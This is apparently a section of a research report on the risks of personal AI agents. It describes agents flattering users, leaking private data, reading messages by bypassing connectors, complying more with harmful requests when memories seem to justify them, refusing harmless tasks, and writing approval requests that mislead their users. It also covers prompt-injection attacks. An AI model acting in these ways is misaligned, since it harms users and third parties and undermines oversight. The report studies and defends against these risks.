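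Users also have to write and update policies, which Willison doubts most people can do. Even if they do, CaMeL controls the agent's actions but doesn't check whether its answers are true, so an injected email could still produce a false summary.

Other secure designs involve the same trade-off. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by researchers from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. The paper's designs deliberately prevent agents from taking on arbitrary tasks. This restriction suits a company that wants an agent to process invoices, but it is much less suitable for a personal agent, which people buy to handle whatever comes up.

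### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and one of the company's AI tools helped them reach the money. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports the company's account.

- **June:** An engineer who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency, clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a doctored version of a common programming tool. Binance replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets.
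- **September:** A second engineer, who was looking for a new job, had interviews with a fictitious company and downloaded its "assignment" onto a work computer. The assignment contained malicious code that the computer's security software didn't detect.
- **20 October:** From that computer, the attackers used an internal AI tool to take over the computers of the wallet engineer and another colleague. The wallet engineer's machine held a token that gave permission to deploy software.
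- **29 October:** Working from the colleague's computer, the attackers used the stolen credentials to run a script that emptied the wallets.

The first transfers took four minutes. According to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), the thefts continued for nearly four hours, though Binance froze about $2.85 billion. The company says it is repaying its customers. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

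In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the only new element was the attackers' use of their victim's AI tool. The other steps were a doctored download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and none required a model. Segal's main advice is also old-fashioned, which is to run unknown code on a disposable virtual machine and never on a work computer.

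Binance describes the tool as compromised but doesn't explain how the attackers misused it or mention prompt injection. The attackers may not have needed prompt injection, because they controlled an engineer's computer and could perhaps have given the tool orders as that engineer. If so, training the model to ignore planted text would have made no difference, because the orders would have seemed to come from a legitimate user. Limiting which computers the tool could reach on one engineer's behalf might have stopped them. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

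## What happens to private data once an agent can use it?

An agent can expose private data even when nobody is trying to steal it. It can combine information from parts of a person's life that used to be separate, infer new things from the combination, and pass them to outsiders while doing a task. It also reads messages from other people, who never agreed to this. An agent has to share some personal facts to be useful, so how much personal information it withholds is a poor measure of how well it protects privacy.

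### A health fact in a work email

Suppose a user asks his assistant whether a new epilepsy medicine will make him drowsy, and the assistant saves a note about the medicine. A week later, he asks it to move a Tuesday meeting that clashes with a hospital appointment. The assistant emails his manager that he is seeing a neurologist about his epilepsy and would like to meet on Wednesday instead.

Everything in the email is true. The trouble is that a fact he shared to get medical advice has reached his employer. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out a theory in 2004, contextual integrity, that explains what went wrong. It holds that people keep their privacy when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which they shared it. Describing a flow takes five pieces of information:

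| | Asking about the medicine | Emailing the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Whose information it is | The user's | The user's |
| Who sends it | The user | The agent, in the user's name |
| Who receives it | The assistant | The manager |
| What kind it is | Health | Health |
| On what terms | To get advice | To move a meeting |

The fact is equally private in both columns, but the recipient and the terms of sharing have changed. The manager only needed to know that the user was busy on Tuesday.

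An agent that told no one about the user's epilepsy would handle this email correctly but fail at other tasks. A pharmacist needs to know about the epilepsy before recommending another medicine. The employer's occupational health service needs to know about it if the user asks for different shifts. British drivers who have had a seizure must tell the DVLA, so an agent that left out a seizure when dealing with a driving licence could cause serious trouble.

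An agent can therefore fail by sharing a fact the task doesn't need or by withholding one it does. Contextual integrity won't settle every case, because norms vary. Some people happily tell their manager about a hospital appointment, and an agent that doesn't know its user's habits has to guess whether its user would.

### Joining, inferring and passing on

Before agents, a person's pharmacy emails, work calendar and family messages were in separate accounts, and usually only that person saw all of them. An agent's connectors and memory can bring them together in one prompt. The separation between accounts had protected people partly because combining them was too much work.

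Joined data also supports inferences that no single source would. A user might mention in three separate conversations that she has given up alcohol, cancelled a skiing holiday and wants to postpone a dental X-ray. She has told nobody that she is pregnant, but an agent with all three remarks could guess it. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces MemJoin, a benchmark for privacy risks like this that arise across sessions. Such inferences may be wrong, and they are hard for a user to control. She can't ask the agent to forget something she never said, and deleting one remark may not undo the guess.

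An agent can put its guess into an email, a form or a message to a shop, much as Muse gave out the seller's home address in the keyboard sale. The user may not find out until the recipient replies.

### Do models share only what a task needs?

CIMemories, a benchmark that Mireshghallah and colleagues released in 2025, tests whether a model shares private facts only where appropriate. *Privacy Collapse* (2026), which also uses the benchmark, describes its design. The benchmark puts facts from detailed, invented user profiles into a model's memory, then sets tasks such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. Labels state whether sharing each fact would be appropriate in each task. Medical history, for example, is inappropriate in a loan application. Because the same fact can be necessary in one task and inappropriate in another, a model can't do well by treating a fixed list of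 subjects as secret.

*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports violation rates of up to 69% for leading models, counted fact by fact. This is the worst result rather than a typical one, and it comes from tests of 2025 models with invented users. The labels also depend on somebody's judgement of what is appropriate. Even so, the rate is very high for a task that a tactful human assistant would find fairly easy.

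Much lower rates could still cause problems, because an agent has many chances to overshare in one email. If its memory contains 20 facts that don't belong in the email, and it has an independent 1% chance of including each, it has an 18% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰).

One possible cause, according to *Privacy Collapse*, is that a model fine-tuned to be helpful may learn that using more of what it remembers is always better. In the paper's example, a model brings up an inheritance dispute in a visa application. This can happen even when the training data contains nothing harmful, and a developer who tests only whether the model has become more helpful could easily miss it.

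### What five products stored and showed

CIMemories tests models with a memory that researchers supply. The FORGETMENOT study, by Jarin and colleagues, tested commercial products instead. The researchers invented two people and opened free accounts for them on ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. Each person had 83 personal details in 11 categories, including health, money, family and traumatic events. The researchers made these details unusual so that a model would be unlikely to guess them.

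In one version of the experiment, the invented user mentioned the details naturally while asking for help with everyday tasks. In the other, the user pasted in a document or email that contained both the details and words such as "remember", then asked for something like a summary. The researchers questioned each account with all its memory on, after deleting the chat history, and again after deleting everything. The study took about 3,800 sessions.

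The table gives the results for the everyday conversations. The first three columns of figures are shares of the 83 details, measured after the researchers deleted the chat history but not the saved memory. The last column is the share of direct questions that still produced the right detail after they deleted everything.

| Product | Stored | Shown on the memory page | Revealed by direct questions | Disclosed after full deletion |
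|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 71% | 26.7% |
| Replika | 59% | 39% | 48% | 13.4% |
| Copilot | 40% | 0% | 35% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 34% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 25% | 0.6% |

A detail counts as "stored" if it appeared on the product's memory page or in an answer to an ordinary question about what the product remembered. The researchers couldn't look inside the companies' systems, so the true figures may be higher. Products that stored less overall didn't necessarily avoid sensitive subjects, since Claude stored the fewest details but kept all the financial ones.

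The paper's abstract puts the gap between visible and stored memory at "around 20% on average", meaning a difference of 21.2 percentage points, or about 18 of the 83 details. On average, memory pages showed 21% of the details and direct questions revealed 42%, so the pages showed about half of what a user could get by asking, not a fifth or four-fifths. The gap varied widely between products. Claude had none, while Gemini and Copilot showed none of the details they had stored.

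Asking "What do you remember about me?" revealed 23% on average, little more than the memory pages did. Users learn more by asking about one fact at a time, but even then an assistant's denial that it has a fact may be false. Copilot told one invented user that it did not have her birth date, then gave it in response to a more manipulative prompt.

Pasted text containing "remember" usually made the products store more. The share stored rose from 40% to 65% for Copilot and from 31% to 47% for Claude, but fell from 59% to 47% for Replika. Claude also stored phone numbers and email addresses, which it had not done before. An old email that ends "remember, my surgery is on the 14th" could have this effect even if nobody intended to plant a memory.

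### What survived deletion

The researchers waited 48 hours after deleting everything, because companies warn that deletion can take time. ChatGPT still disclosed details including a bowel disease, drug use and estrangement from parents. It answered 26.7% of direct questions with the right detail, a small drop from 35% before the final deletion, when only saved memories were left.

Copilot's results are harder to interpret. Deletion reduced disclosure only from 24.8% to 23.8% in the accounts with everyday conversations, but from 33.3% to 1.9% in the accounts with pasted text. Copilot presumably uses the same deletion process for both, so the difference may come from timing or from something peculiar to an account. A few disclosures could also be lucky guesses, since a question about relationship status has few possible answers, but a guess is unlikely to name a specific bowel disease.

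After deletion, Gemini and Claude disclosed almost nothing in the everyday accounts, but in the pasted-text accounts Gemini disclosed 7.9% and Claude 5.0%. These results suggest that a product can have a useful memory and still delete most of it properly.

### The Gemini email test

So far, the products had only repeated the invented users' details back to those users' own accounts. In a further test, the researchers let Gemini send email. They counted a detail as leaked if it appeared in the email but not in the conversation that led to it, since it could then only have come from memory.

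Gemini leaked private details 31.9% of the time, and it leaked 59 of the 83 details (71%) at least once. The leaked details included a home address, a mother's maiden name, an immigration status, emergency treatment after a miscarriage, and heavy drinking with blackouts. Gemini leaked only about 10% of identifiers, such as passport numbers. It seems to classify a passport number as private more readily than a miscarriage, although most people would mind the disclosure of a miscarriage more.

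The 31.9% figure comes from prompts meant to draw out stored details, in accounts that had received the pasted text, so it doesn't measure how likely an ordinary email from Gemini is to contain something private. The researchers also counted every disclosure as a leak, whether or not the recipient had a proper use for it. They tested only Gemini because the other products didn't complete such tasks on their own, so the result can't show whether Gemini is worse than its competitors.

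Two invented people are enough to show that a product can fail to delete something or can put a memory into an email, but too few to estimate how often this happens to real users. Most of the 3,800 sessions repeated questions to the same accounts, which makes the results more precise but adds no new kinds of people. The invented people had also revealed far more than most users would, and paid versions may behave differently. Dash and colleagues' study of 80 real ChatGPT users is a better guide to what ChatGPT's memory of an ordinary person contains, though it didn't test deletion or email.

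### Muse's bank balances and the Signal reminder

In November 2026 Reuters reported on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted behaviour by Muse. While one employee was chatting with Muse about tides and weather for fishing, it gave his balances as $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never told Muse about a bank account, and he feared the figures were somebody else's. Other employees received messages about a childcare request they hadn't made and products they hadn't ordered.

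These posts show that Muse sent the messages, but not where the figures came from. Reuters could not determine whether Muse was revealing other people's data or making it up. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team suspected it was making the data up. *'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told colleagues that built-in prompts push Muse to engage users between sessions, and that it seemed to invent messages in response. He said the invented messages tended to be about uncomfortable subjects such as money and security.

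Meta's spokesperson called the cases "isolated incidents" and said that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, which the company had already dealt with. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) goes further and states that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations", but Reuters' own account doesn't support that. Hallucination is the more likely explanation, because models easily produce exact-looking figures and Meta runs each user's agent on a separate virtual computer. Meta's records could presumably settle the question by showing whether the model had received a real balance, but the employee had no way to check. If the balances were invented, nobody's privacy was breached, but he still couldn't trust what Muse told him about money.

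The evidence about Signal, an encrypted messaging app, is much stronger. Another employee was surprised when Muse reminded her to answer a Signal message from her sister. She didn't recall giving Muse access to other apps. A colleague then found that his Muse had default permission to read notifications on Android phones.

Reuters reproduced the access with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group. When testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on an Android phone, it took the text from notifications. On a Mac, it used screenshots and Apple's accessibility tools for people with disabilities. In both cases it bypassed Meta's own connector system and relied on permissions from the initial set-up. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

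Meta replied that Android users have to opt in to notification access, which any app can request, and that Mac users have to confirm their choice twice. It also told Ma that employees use different versions of Muse than the public does, which might explain the colleague's default setting. But even a user who knowingly allowed access to notifications might have been thinking of deliveries and calendar alerts, not private messages from her sister.

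### People who never signed up

An agent connected to a mailbox or messaging app can access messages from everyone who writes to its user, including people who may not have agreed to this. Signal's encryption prevents anyone between two phones from reading a message, but the recipient's phone has to decrypt the message to display it, and an agent on that phone can then read it too.

Muse also appears to organise what it learns about these people. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports that Muse's internal instructions cover users' contacts, including people who don't use Muse. According to Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026), WIRED found that the instructions call for hourly updates to a page on each person in the user's life. InternetUA's *Досьє на кожного* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same findings, says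 a page may contain the person's job, where they live, important dates, past conflicts, how close they are to the user, and ideas for presents or reasons to call. Researchers obtained the instructions by asking Muse for them.

The instructions show what Meta wants Muse to record, not what any actual page contains. Some of it is as harmless as a birthday in an address book. Meta replied that Muse uses only public sources and information that users choose to share, that other people's assistants can't access that information, and that users can clear it at any time. These safeguards all depend on the user or Meta. A friend who mentioned a marital quarrel in confidence has no say in whether it goes on the page about her, and will probably never know that the page exists.

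People have always had to trust those they write to, but AI amplifies the risk. Freedom of the Press Foundation makes both points in *chatgpt gets all up in your imessages*, which is about linking ChatGPT to Apple's messaging app. It notes that contacts could already screenshot a message and store it with any cloud provider. Connecting an agent differs from forwarding a screenshot because a single decision covers thousands of messages, most of which the user has forgotten.

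On 20 November, Signal responded to AI assistants by restricting screenshots in its phone apps. Klosowski (2026), in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, calls this a useful new barrier and notes that it is on by default. Bot Mutiny's *Signal Restricts Screenshots to Block OS AI Agents* (2026) reports that Signal considers the fix "incomplete", because agents may still reach content through files on the device. The restriction also doesn't appear to block either route Muse took in Reuters' tests, since one used Android notifications and the other used a Mac. Users can switch the protection off, which exposes their contacts' messages as well as their own.

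### Which remedies address which problem

The main technical remedies are separate memories for different settings, minimal access, expiry dates and reliable deletion. Each helps more with some of the four changes than with others.

| Remedy | Joining data | Drawing inferences | Passing facts to outsiders | Taking in other people's messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate memories | Prevents it between settings | Limits them to one setting's data | Keeps out facts from other settings | Little effect |
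| Minimal access | Less to join | Less to infer from | Less to pass on | Fewer messages taken in |
| Expiry | Stops data building up | Removes old evidence | No effect on recent facts | Shortens storage |
| Real deletion | Only afterwards | Only if it covers the inferences too | Can't recall a sent email | Only if the user deletes them |

Separation would help most in the case of the epilepsy email. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* points out that existing systems generally give the model its memories as one flat list and leave it to work out which are relevant. The paper examines grouping the list by area of life, which may help the model choose but still leaves the medical note in the prompt. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) and *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) propose stricter limits based on the audience. If software removes the medical note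 before the model writes to the manager, the model can't repeat it.

The boundaries between settings such as work and private life are difficult to draw. To rearrange the user's working day, the agent needs to know about his hospital appointment. Software could pass on only "busy from nine to eleven", as shared calendars already do, but somebody has to design such an exchange for each kind of fact. A colleague who is also a close friend belongs to both settings. A note filed under the wrong setting would still leak, as it does now.

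Minimal access is the only one of the four that reduces every problem, but it also reduces the agent's usefulness the most. An agent looking for a delivery date could search only the courier's emails, but the agent that renewed the driving licence didn't know in advance which old email contained an address. The limit also has to cover every route to the data. Muse's users could leave Signal unconnected and still have their messages read, because the same text appeared in notifications and screenshots.

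Expiry works well for facts that are true only for a limited time, such as the vegan daughter's stay until June. It would not have helped with the epilepsy email, which the agent wrote only a week after the question about the medicine. Shorter time limits would prevent more leaks but also make users repeat themselves.

Deletion has to cover every copy of a fact and whatever the system inferred from it. Jarin and colleagues want regulators to require "functional deletion", meaning that the information no longer affects any answer or tool call. Their results suggest that only some products are already close to this. Data protection law gives people rights over data about them, but in practice the agent's user controls deletion. The sister can set her Signal messages to disappear after a day, but this doesn't delete copies an agent has already made.

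## Does personalisation make a model less honest, less safe or less loyal?

Personalisation often makes a model less honest, mainly on questions of judgement, where it becomes more likely to take the user's side. It can also make a model more likely to help with harmful requests, although knowing a user's circumstances makes some advice safer. These effects vary widely in size between models. An agent is loyal if it puts its principal's interests ahead of its provider's and everyone else's, and this depends on the provider's incentives as well as on the model.

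### Taking the user's side

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Researchers test whether personal data increases it by asking the same model the same question with and without information about the user.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real chat histories from 38 students at American colleges, who each sent the researchers' chatbot an average of 90 messages over two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum, whose members had judged in each case that the person asking was in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong.

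| Model | Sycophantic answers with no history | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a short profile drawn from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

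Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with the user in 30% of its answers without a user profile and in roughly 75% with one. The profile may not account for the whole increase, because the prompt that contained it also told the model to personalise its answers. Unrelated conversations with no personal details also raised sycophancy, by 5 to 15 points in three of the models, so any long prompt may produce part of the effect.

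*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users. It counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for some correction or doubt. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised this kind of agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Every model showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

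A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to what the profile contained. The effect shrank to between 2.4 and 3.5 points when a long conversation came between the profile and the message. The user's manner mattered more. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% for users who invited it.

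### Judgement suffers more than facts

Notes made by a memory system can mislead a model more than the full conversation they summarise. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a plausible misconception. A model then answered a multiple-choice question on the same subject, given either the full conversation or notes on it from one of three commercial memory systems. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had got right with no context.

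| In GPT-5.2's prompt | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

With the notes, GPT-5.2 gave only two or three fewer correct answers in a hundred on science and medicine, but far fewer on moral dilemmas, even though the researchers had chosen dilemmas on which most people agree. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the same pattern, and its failure rate on the moral questions rose from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0's notes.

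The likely cause is the extraction step, which selects what to store. Mem0 tends to record what the user claimed and drop the assistant's objection. Its sycophancy rate on moral dilemmas was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user (43.7%) or objected (42.1%). When the user had admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 6.9%.

This is a fault in the design of the notes, and developers can largely fix it. Replacing Mem0's notes with a summary of both sides of the conversation cut GPT-5.2's sycophancy rate on moral dilemmas from 41.0% to 12.8%. The summaries also did slightly better on a separate test of factual recall, which used much longer histories. The researchers measured sycophancy only on short conversations, and they expect summaries to work less well as histories lengthen and the stored claims contradict one another.

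In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) also found no systematic increase in sycophancy on factual questions. They gave nine models randomly chosen profiles of invented users. The models became more emotionally supportive, but when they gave personal advice they also challenged the user's view of the problem more often, so personalisation doesn't have to mean agreement. For example, a model that knows someone is anxious and conscientious can suggest that their own high standards are causing the problem. However, the random profiles may have given the models less to agree with than a record of the user's opinions would.

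### Notes that turn into advice

An agent that writes its own notes can carry a user's mistaken opinion into later tasks. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who insists that throwing things away is never right and prefers a method called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saves this in its notes. When the user asks for a decluttering guide for clients in a new conversation, the agent tells the clients to catalogue every item.

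Across 16 models and two agent frameworks, later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it hadn't. Agents may be more likely to save claims they already accept, so saving may not explain the whole gap. But a gap of 28 points remained when the researchers compared runs of the same task. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note also made the claim sound more settled than the user had.

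Newer models did much better. In one of the frameworks, the overall failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. But among the latest models from four developers, a saved claim more than doubled the failure rate, from 16.8% to 40.8%.

Users can reduce the problem by correcting the note. In tests on one model, asking the agent to edit or delete its note worked better than taking the claim back in conversation. A firm instruction not to save the claim reduced failures to about the level of runs with no saved claim.

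*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more alarming figure, a median sycophancy failure rate of about 97% across 18 models. That figure is a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a failure if even one of three answers was sycophantic. Their test of a remedy is more informative. When software passed on only memories that closely matched the question, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%, removing nearly all the benefit of memory.

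In most of these experiments, researchers plant a belief in memory and then ask about it. Dash and colleagues looked at real saved memories and found at least one belief in those of 28 of their 65 ChatGPT users.

### When a memory excuses a harmful request

A model may refuse a harmful request from a stranger but accept the same request from a user whose personal history seems to explain it. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, call this "intent legitimation". In their example, a model that remembers a user's hiking trips mistakes a dangerous question for an innocent one about campfires. The model's memory of the user is accurate, and nobody has tampered with it.

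The researchers built a benchmark, PS-Bench, to measure the effect. They gave agents harmless conversation histories from ten invented people, covering topics such as hobbies, work and plans. They then sent them harmful requests from existing safety tests, in eight categories including self-harm, financial crime and abuse. Each agent drew on three memories per request. The researchers compared its responses with those of the same model given the same request and no memories.

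| Model | Harmful answers without memory | With memory (range across five memory systems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% |

The paper's increases of 15.8% to 243.7% are relative to these starting rates. The largest increase took DeepSeek-V3.2 from 9.0% to 30.9%. On requests about self-harm, the same model's rate rose from 1% to between 20% and 40%, depending on the memory system.

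Two further results support the explanation that memories make a request look innocent. When the researchers added conversations on a single theme, such as money worries, harmful answers increased mainly for requests related to that theme. If longer prompts alone had weakened the model's caution, harmful answers should have increased across all categories. In Qwen3-8B, adding memories also moved the model's internal numerical representation of a harmful request closer to those of harmless requests.

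In the proposed fix, the agent looks for memories that might make the request seem justified, then inserts a reminder not to use personal information as an excuse before the model answers. With GPT-4o mini, this cut harmful answers from 28.7% to 19.6% in one memory system and from 28.5% to 19.4% in another, both below the rate without memory. In both systems, the agent used its memories about as well as before. In a third, harmful answers fell less, from 29.7% to 24.1%, and the score for using memories correctly dropped by nearly a fifth.

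All five models are old by late-2026 standards and had no tools, so the rates may not apply to current agents. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) tested agents with tools and found a weak effect in the opposite direction. A short biography mentioning an office job and ordinary hobbies generally made agents complete fewer harmful tasks. Adding the sentence "I have a mental health condition" often lowered the number a little further, though not reliably. The biography was unrelated to the tasks and gave no excuse for them, which may be why the result differs from PS-Bench.

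The extra caution also affected harmless tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's average score on these fell from 59.5% with no biography to 50.7% with one, and to 44.6% when the biography mentioned the mental health condition. An agent that remembers such a condition might therefore do worse on tasks unrelated to its user's health.

### When personal details make advice safer

Sometimes a model gives unsafe advice because it has too little information about the user. A plan for losing weight quickly may be reasonable for most adults but dangerous for someone with a history of anorexia. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem by giving GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money without any information about the user. Another model then scored the safety of each answer out of seven, first for a generic user and then for particular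 people whom health and finance professionals had described.

For the most vulnerable people, the average score fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"), even though the answers were the same. The researchers then included as many as five facts about the person in the question. This raised the score to almost 4, so the models did use the information, but the score was still below 5. The researchers had not formally checked the scoring model against human experts, so the direction of these changes is more trustworthy than their size.

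Memory could supply such facts even if the user doesn't think of them. A fact that helps a model protect the user in one conversation can make it more likely to comply with a harmful request in another. A record of depression should make a model more careful when the user asks about medication doses, but PS-Bench suggests that it may sometimes make the model less careful.

### Does personal data make a model more persuasive?

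A system that knows a person well might also be better at changing their mind. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4% of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness. Without them, it wasn't reliably more persuasive.

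Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, found that personal data added much less to a model's persuasiveness than training or instructions did. In experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues, personalised arguments changed people's views by less than one percentage point more than generic arguments did. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

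Salvi and colleagues' main result compares a model that had personal data with a human who didn't, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of the model. Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalised models with generic ones in a far larger sample, so their study is better evidence of what personal data adds. It suggests that a few facts about a person add little. Neither study gave a model years of a person's messages or a long relationship in which to use them, so a personal agent could have a larger effect.

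Personal information can also help a user persuade the model. Kelley and Riedl simulated ten-round debates between two copies of one model and found that the defending copy abandoned its position significantly more often when its opponent's arguments drew on personal experience. An agent that is supposed to warn its user against a bad purchase could be talked out of the warning in the same way.

### Who gains from the agent's choice?

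Suppose a user asks an agent to renew her car insurance. One policy costs £400. Another costs £430 and is no better, but earns the agent's provider a £50 commission. The provider may also have her emails from last year, which show that she accepted a £60 increase without complaint, so it can predict that she won't object to paying £30 more.

Search engines have a similar conflict of interest, but they show the user a list, label the advertisements and let her choose. If one company holds the data, ranks the options and makes the purchase, she may see only the result.

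Companies' promises have mostly been about advertising. When OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised to label them, to keep them from influencing answers and not to sell users' data to advertisers. Anthropic said the following month that Claude would stay free of ads. Meta, by contrast, began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise ads on Facebook and Instagram in most countries in December 2025.

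A promise about advertisements doesn't cover every way a company can profit from a purchase. When OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, a way to buy products inside ChatGPT, in September 2025, shops paid it a fee on each sale. OpenAI said the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT showed. But when several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout. This favoured the shops that paid OpenAI, though it may well have been convenient for users too.

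### Agents that bargain badly

An agent with no conflict of interest can also fail its principal by choosing badly among offers. In 2025, Microsoft researchers built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. All the models they tested strongly favoured the first offer. As a result, replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. Sellers could also manipulate some of the models, including through prompt injection.

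In Anthropic's Project Deal (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees, each with a budget of $100, and agreed 186 deals. Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had a stronger model than others. The stronger model got better deals, but the people with the weaker one didn't seem to notice that they were worse off.

The participants were colleagues trading inexpensive items, so strangers bargaining over larger sums might pay closer attention. But they would still find it hard to tell how well their agent had done, because they would not see the deal a better agent could have got. The user with the £430 insurance policy has the same difficulty, whether her agent overpaid because it was weak or because its provider earned a commission.

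## Can people supervise an agent through permissions and approvals?

People can supervise an agent through permissions and approvals if it asks them only about the actions that matter and shows them enough to judge each one. If it asks about every step, they can face hundreds of requests a day. Nobody can check that many properly, and people start approving them unread.

### What a supervisor needs

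Suppose the agent renewing a user's car insurance has settled on the £430 policy and sends her a message: "Buy this policy for £430?" To answer well, she needs to:

- know what the agent will do, including which policy it will buy and which card it will charge;
- understand the consequences, such as paying £30 more than she would for a policy that is just as good;
- have time to judge, which she doesn't if the message arrives during a meeting and the quote is about to expire;
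- be able to stop the purchase, or reverse it later.

The message shows her the price and lets her stop the purchase, but it doesn't include the £400 policy, so she could read it carefully and still give the wrong answer. The agent usually writes the request itself, and whatever led it to a bad choice can also make the request misleading. If Mythos 5 had needed approval for its attack on the open-source project, it would probably have described the maintainer as simulated.

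None of the common tools meets all four needs.

| Tool | Knowing the action | Understanding the consequences | Time to judge | Stopping or reversing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing permission | Only the type of action | The user has to foresee every case | Plenty, but before the details exist | Withdrawing it stops later actions only |
| Approval request | Yes, if it is specific | Only as far as the request explains them | As long as the agent will wait | Stops the action in advance |
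| Live viewing | Each step as it appears | Left to the viewer | Often seconds | Yes, if the viewer is quick |
| Log | Yes, afterwards | Often clearer by then | Plenty | Too late to stop, sometimes in time to reverse |
| Undo | No | No | Until the effects spread | Reverses some changes |
| Stop button | No | No | No | Stops the rest of the task |

A user who grants a standing permission has to judge actions before knowing their details, which is how the keyboard seller came to let Muse give out his address. Withdrawing the permission may not help much. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to a credit card can take in all the past transactions almost at once. The user can cut off access later, but there is "no taking back" what the agent has already seen.

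A user who watches an agent live can step in at any point. At launch, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent had a "Watch Mode" for sensitive settings, such as a website where the user had signed in to email or a bank account, which paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation. This can keep the user at the screen, but it can't make them pay attention. Having to watch also removes much of the reason for delegating, and is impractical when the agent is supposed to work while its user is asleep.

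Stop and undo are useful only after another tool has shown the user that something is wrong. The keyboard seller could have stopped Muse at any time, but he didn't know about the sale. Undo works best on changes that stay within the user's own account. An agent can move a calendar entry back, but by then the guests may have received the new time and rearranged their day.

### The safeguards in Muse and dots

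*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes how Meta designed Muse on the assumption that the agent may be under attack. Each user's Muse has its own virtual machine, a walled-off part of a larger cloud computer. Inside that machine, Muse works in a further compartment, where it handles text from outside. It never sees the user's real passwords or access tokens, so an attacker who hijacks it can't simply make it reveal them. A component called Sentinel, which Muse can't override, handles every interaction with the outside world. Separate models and classifiers also check the main model's inputs and outputs for prompt injections.

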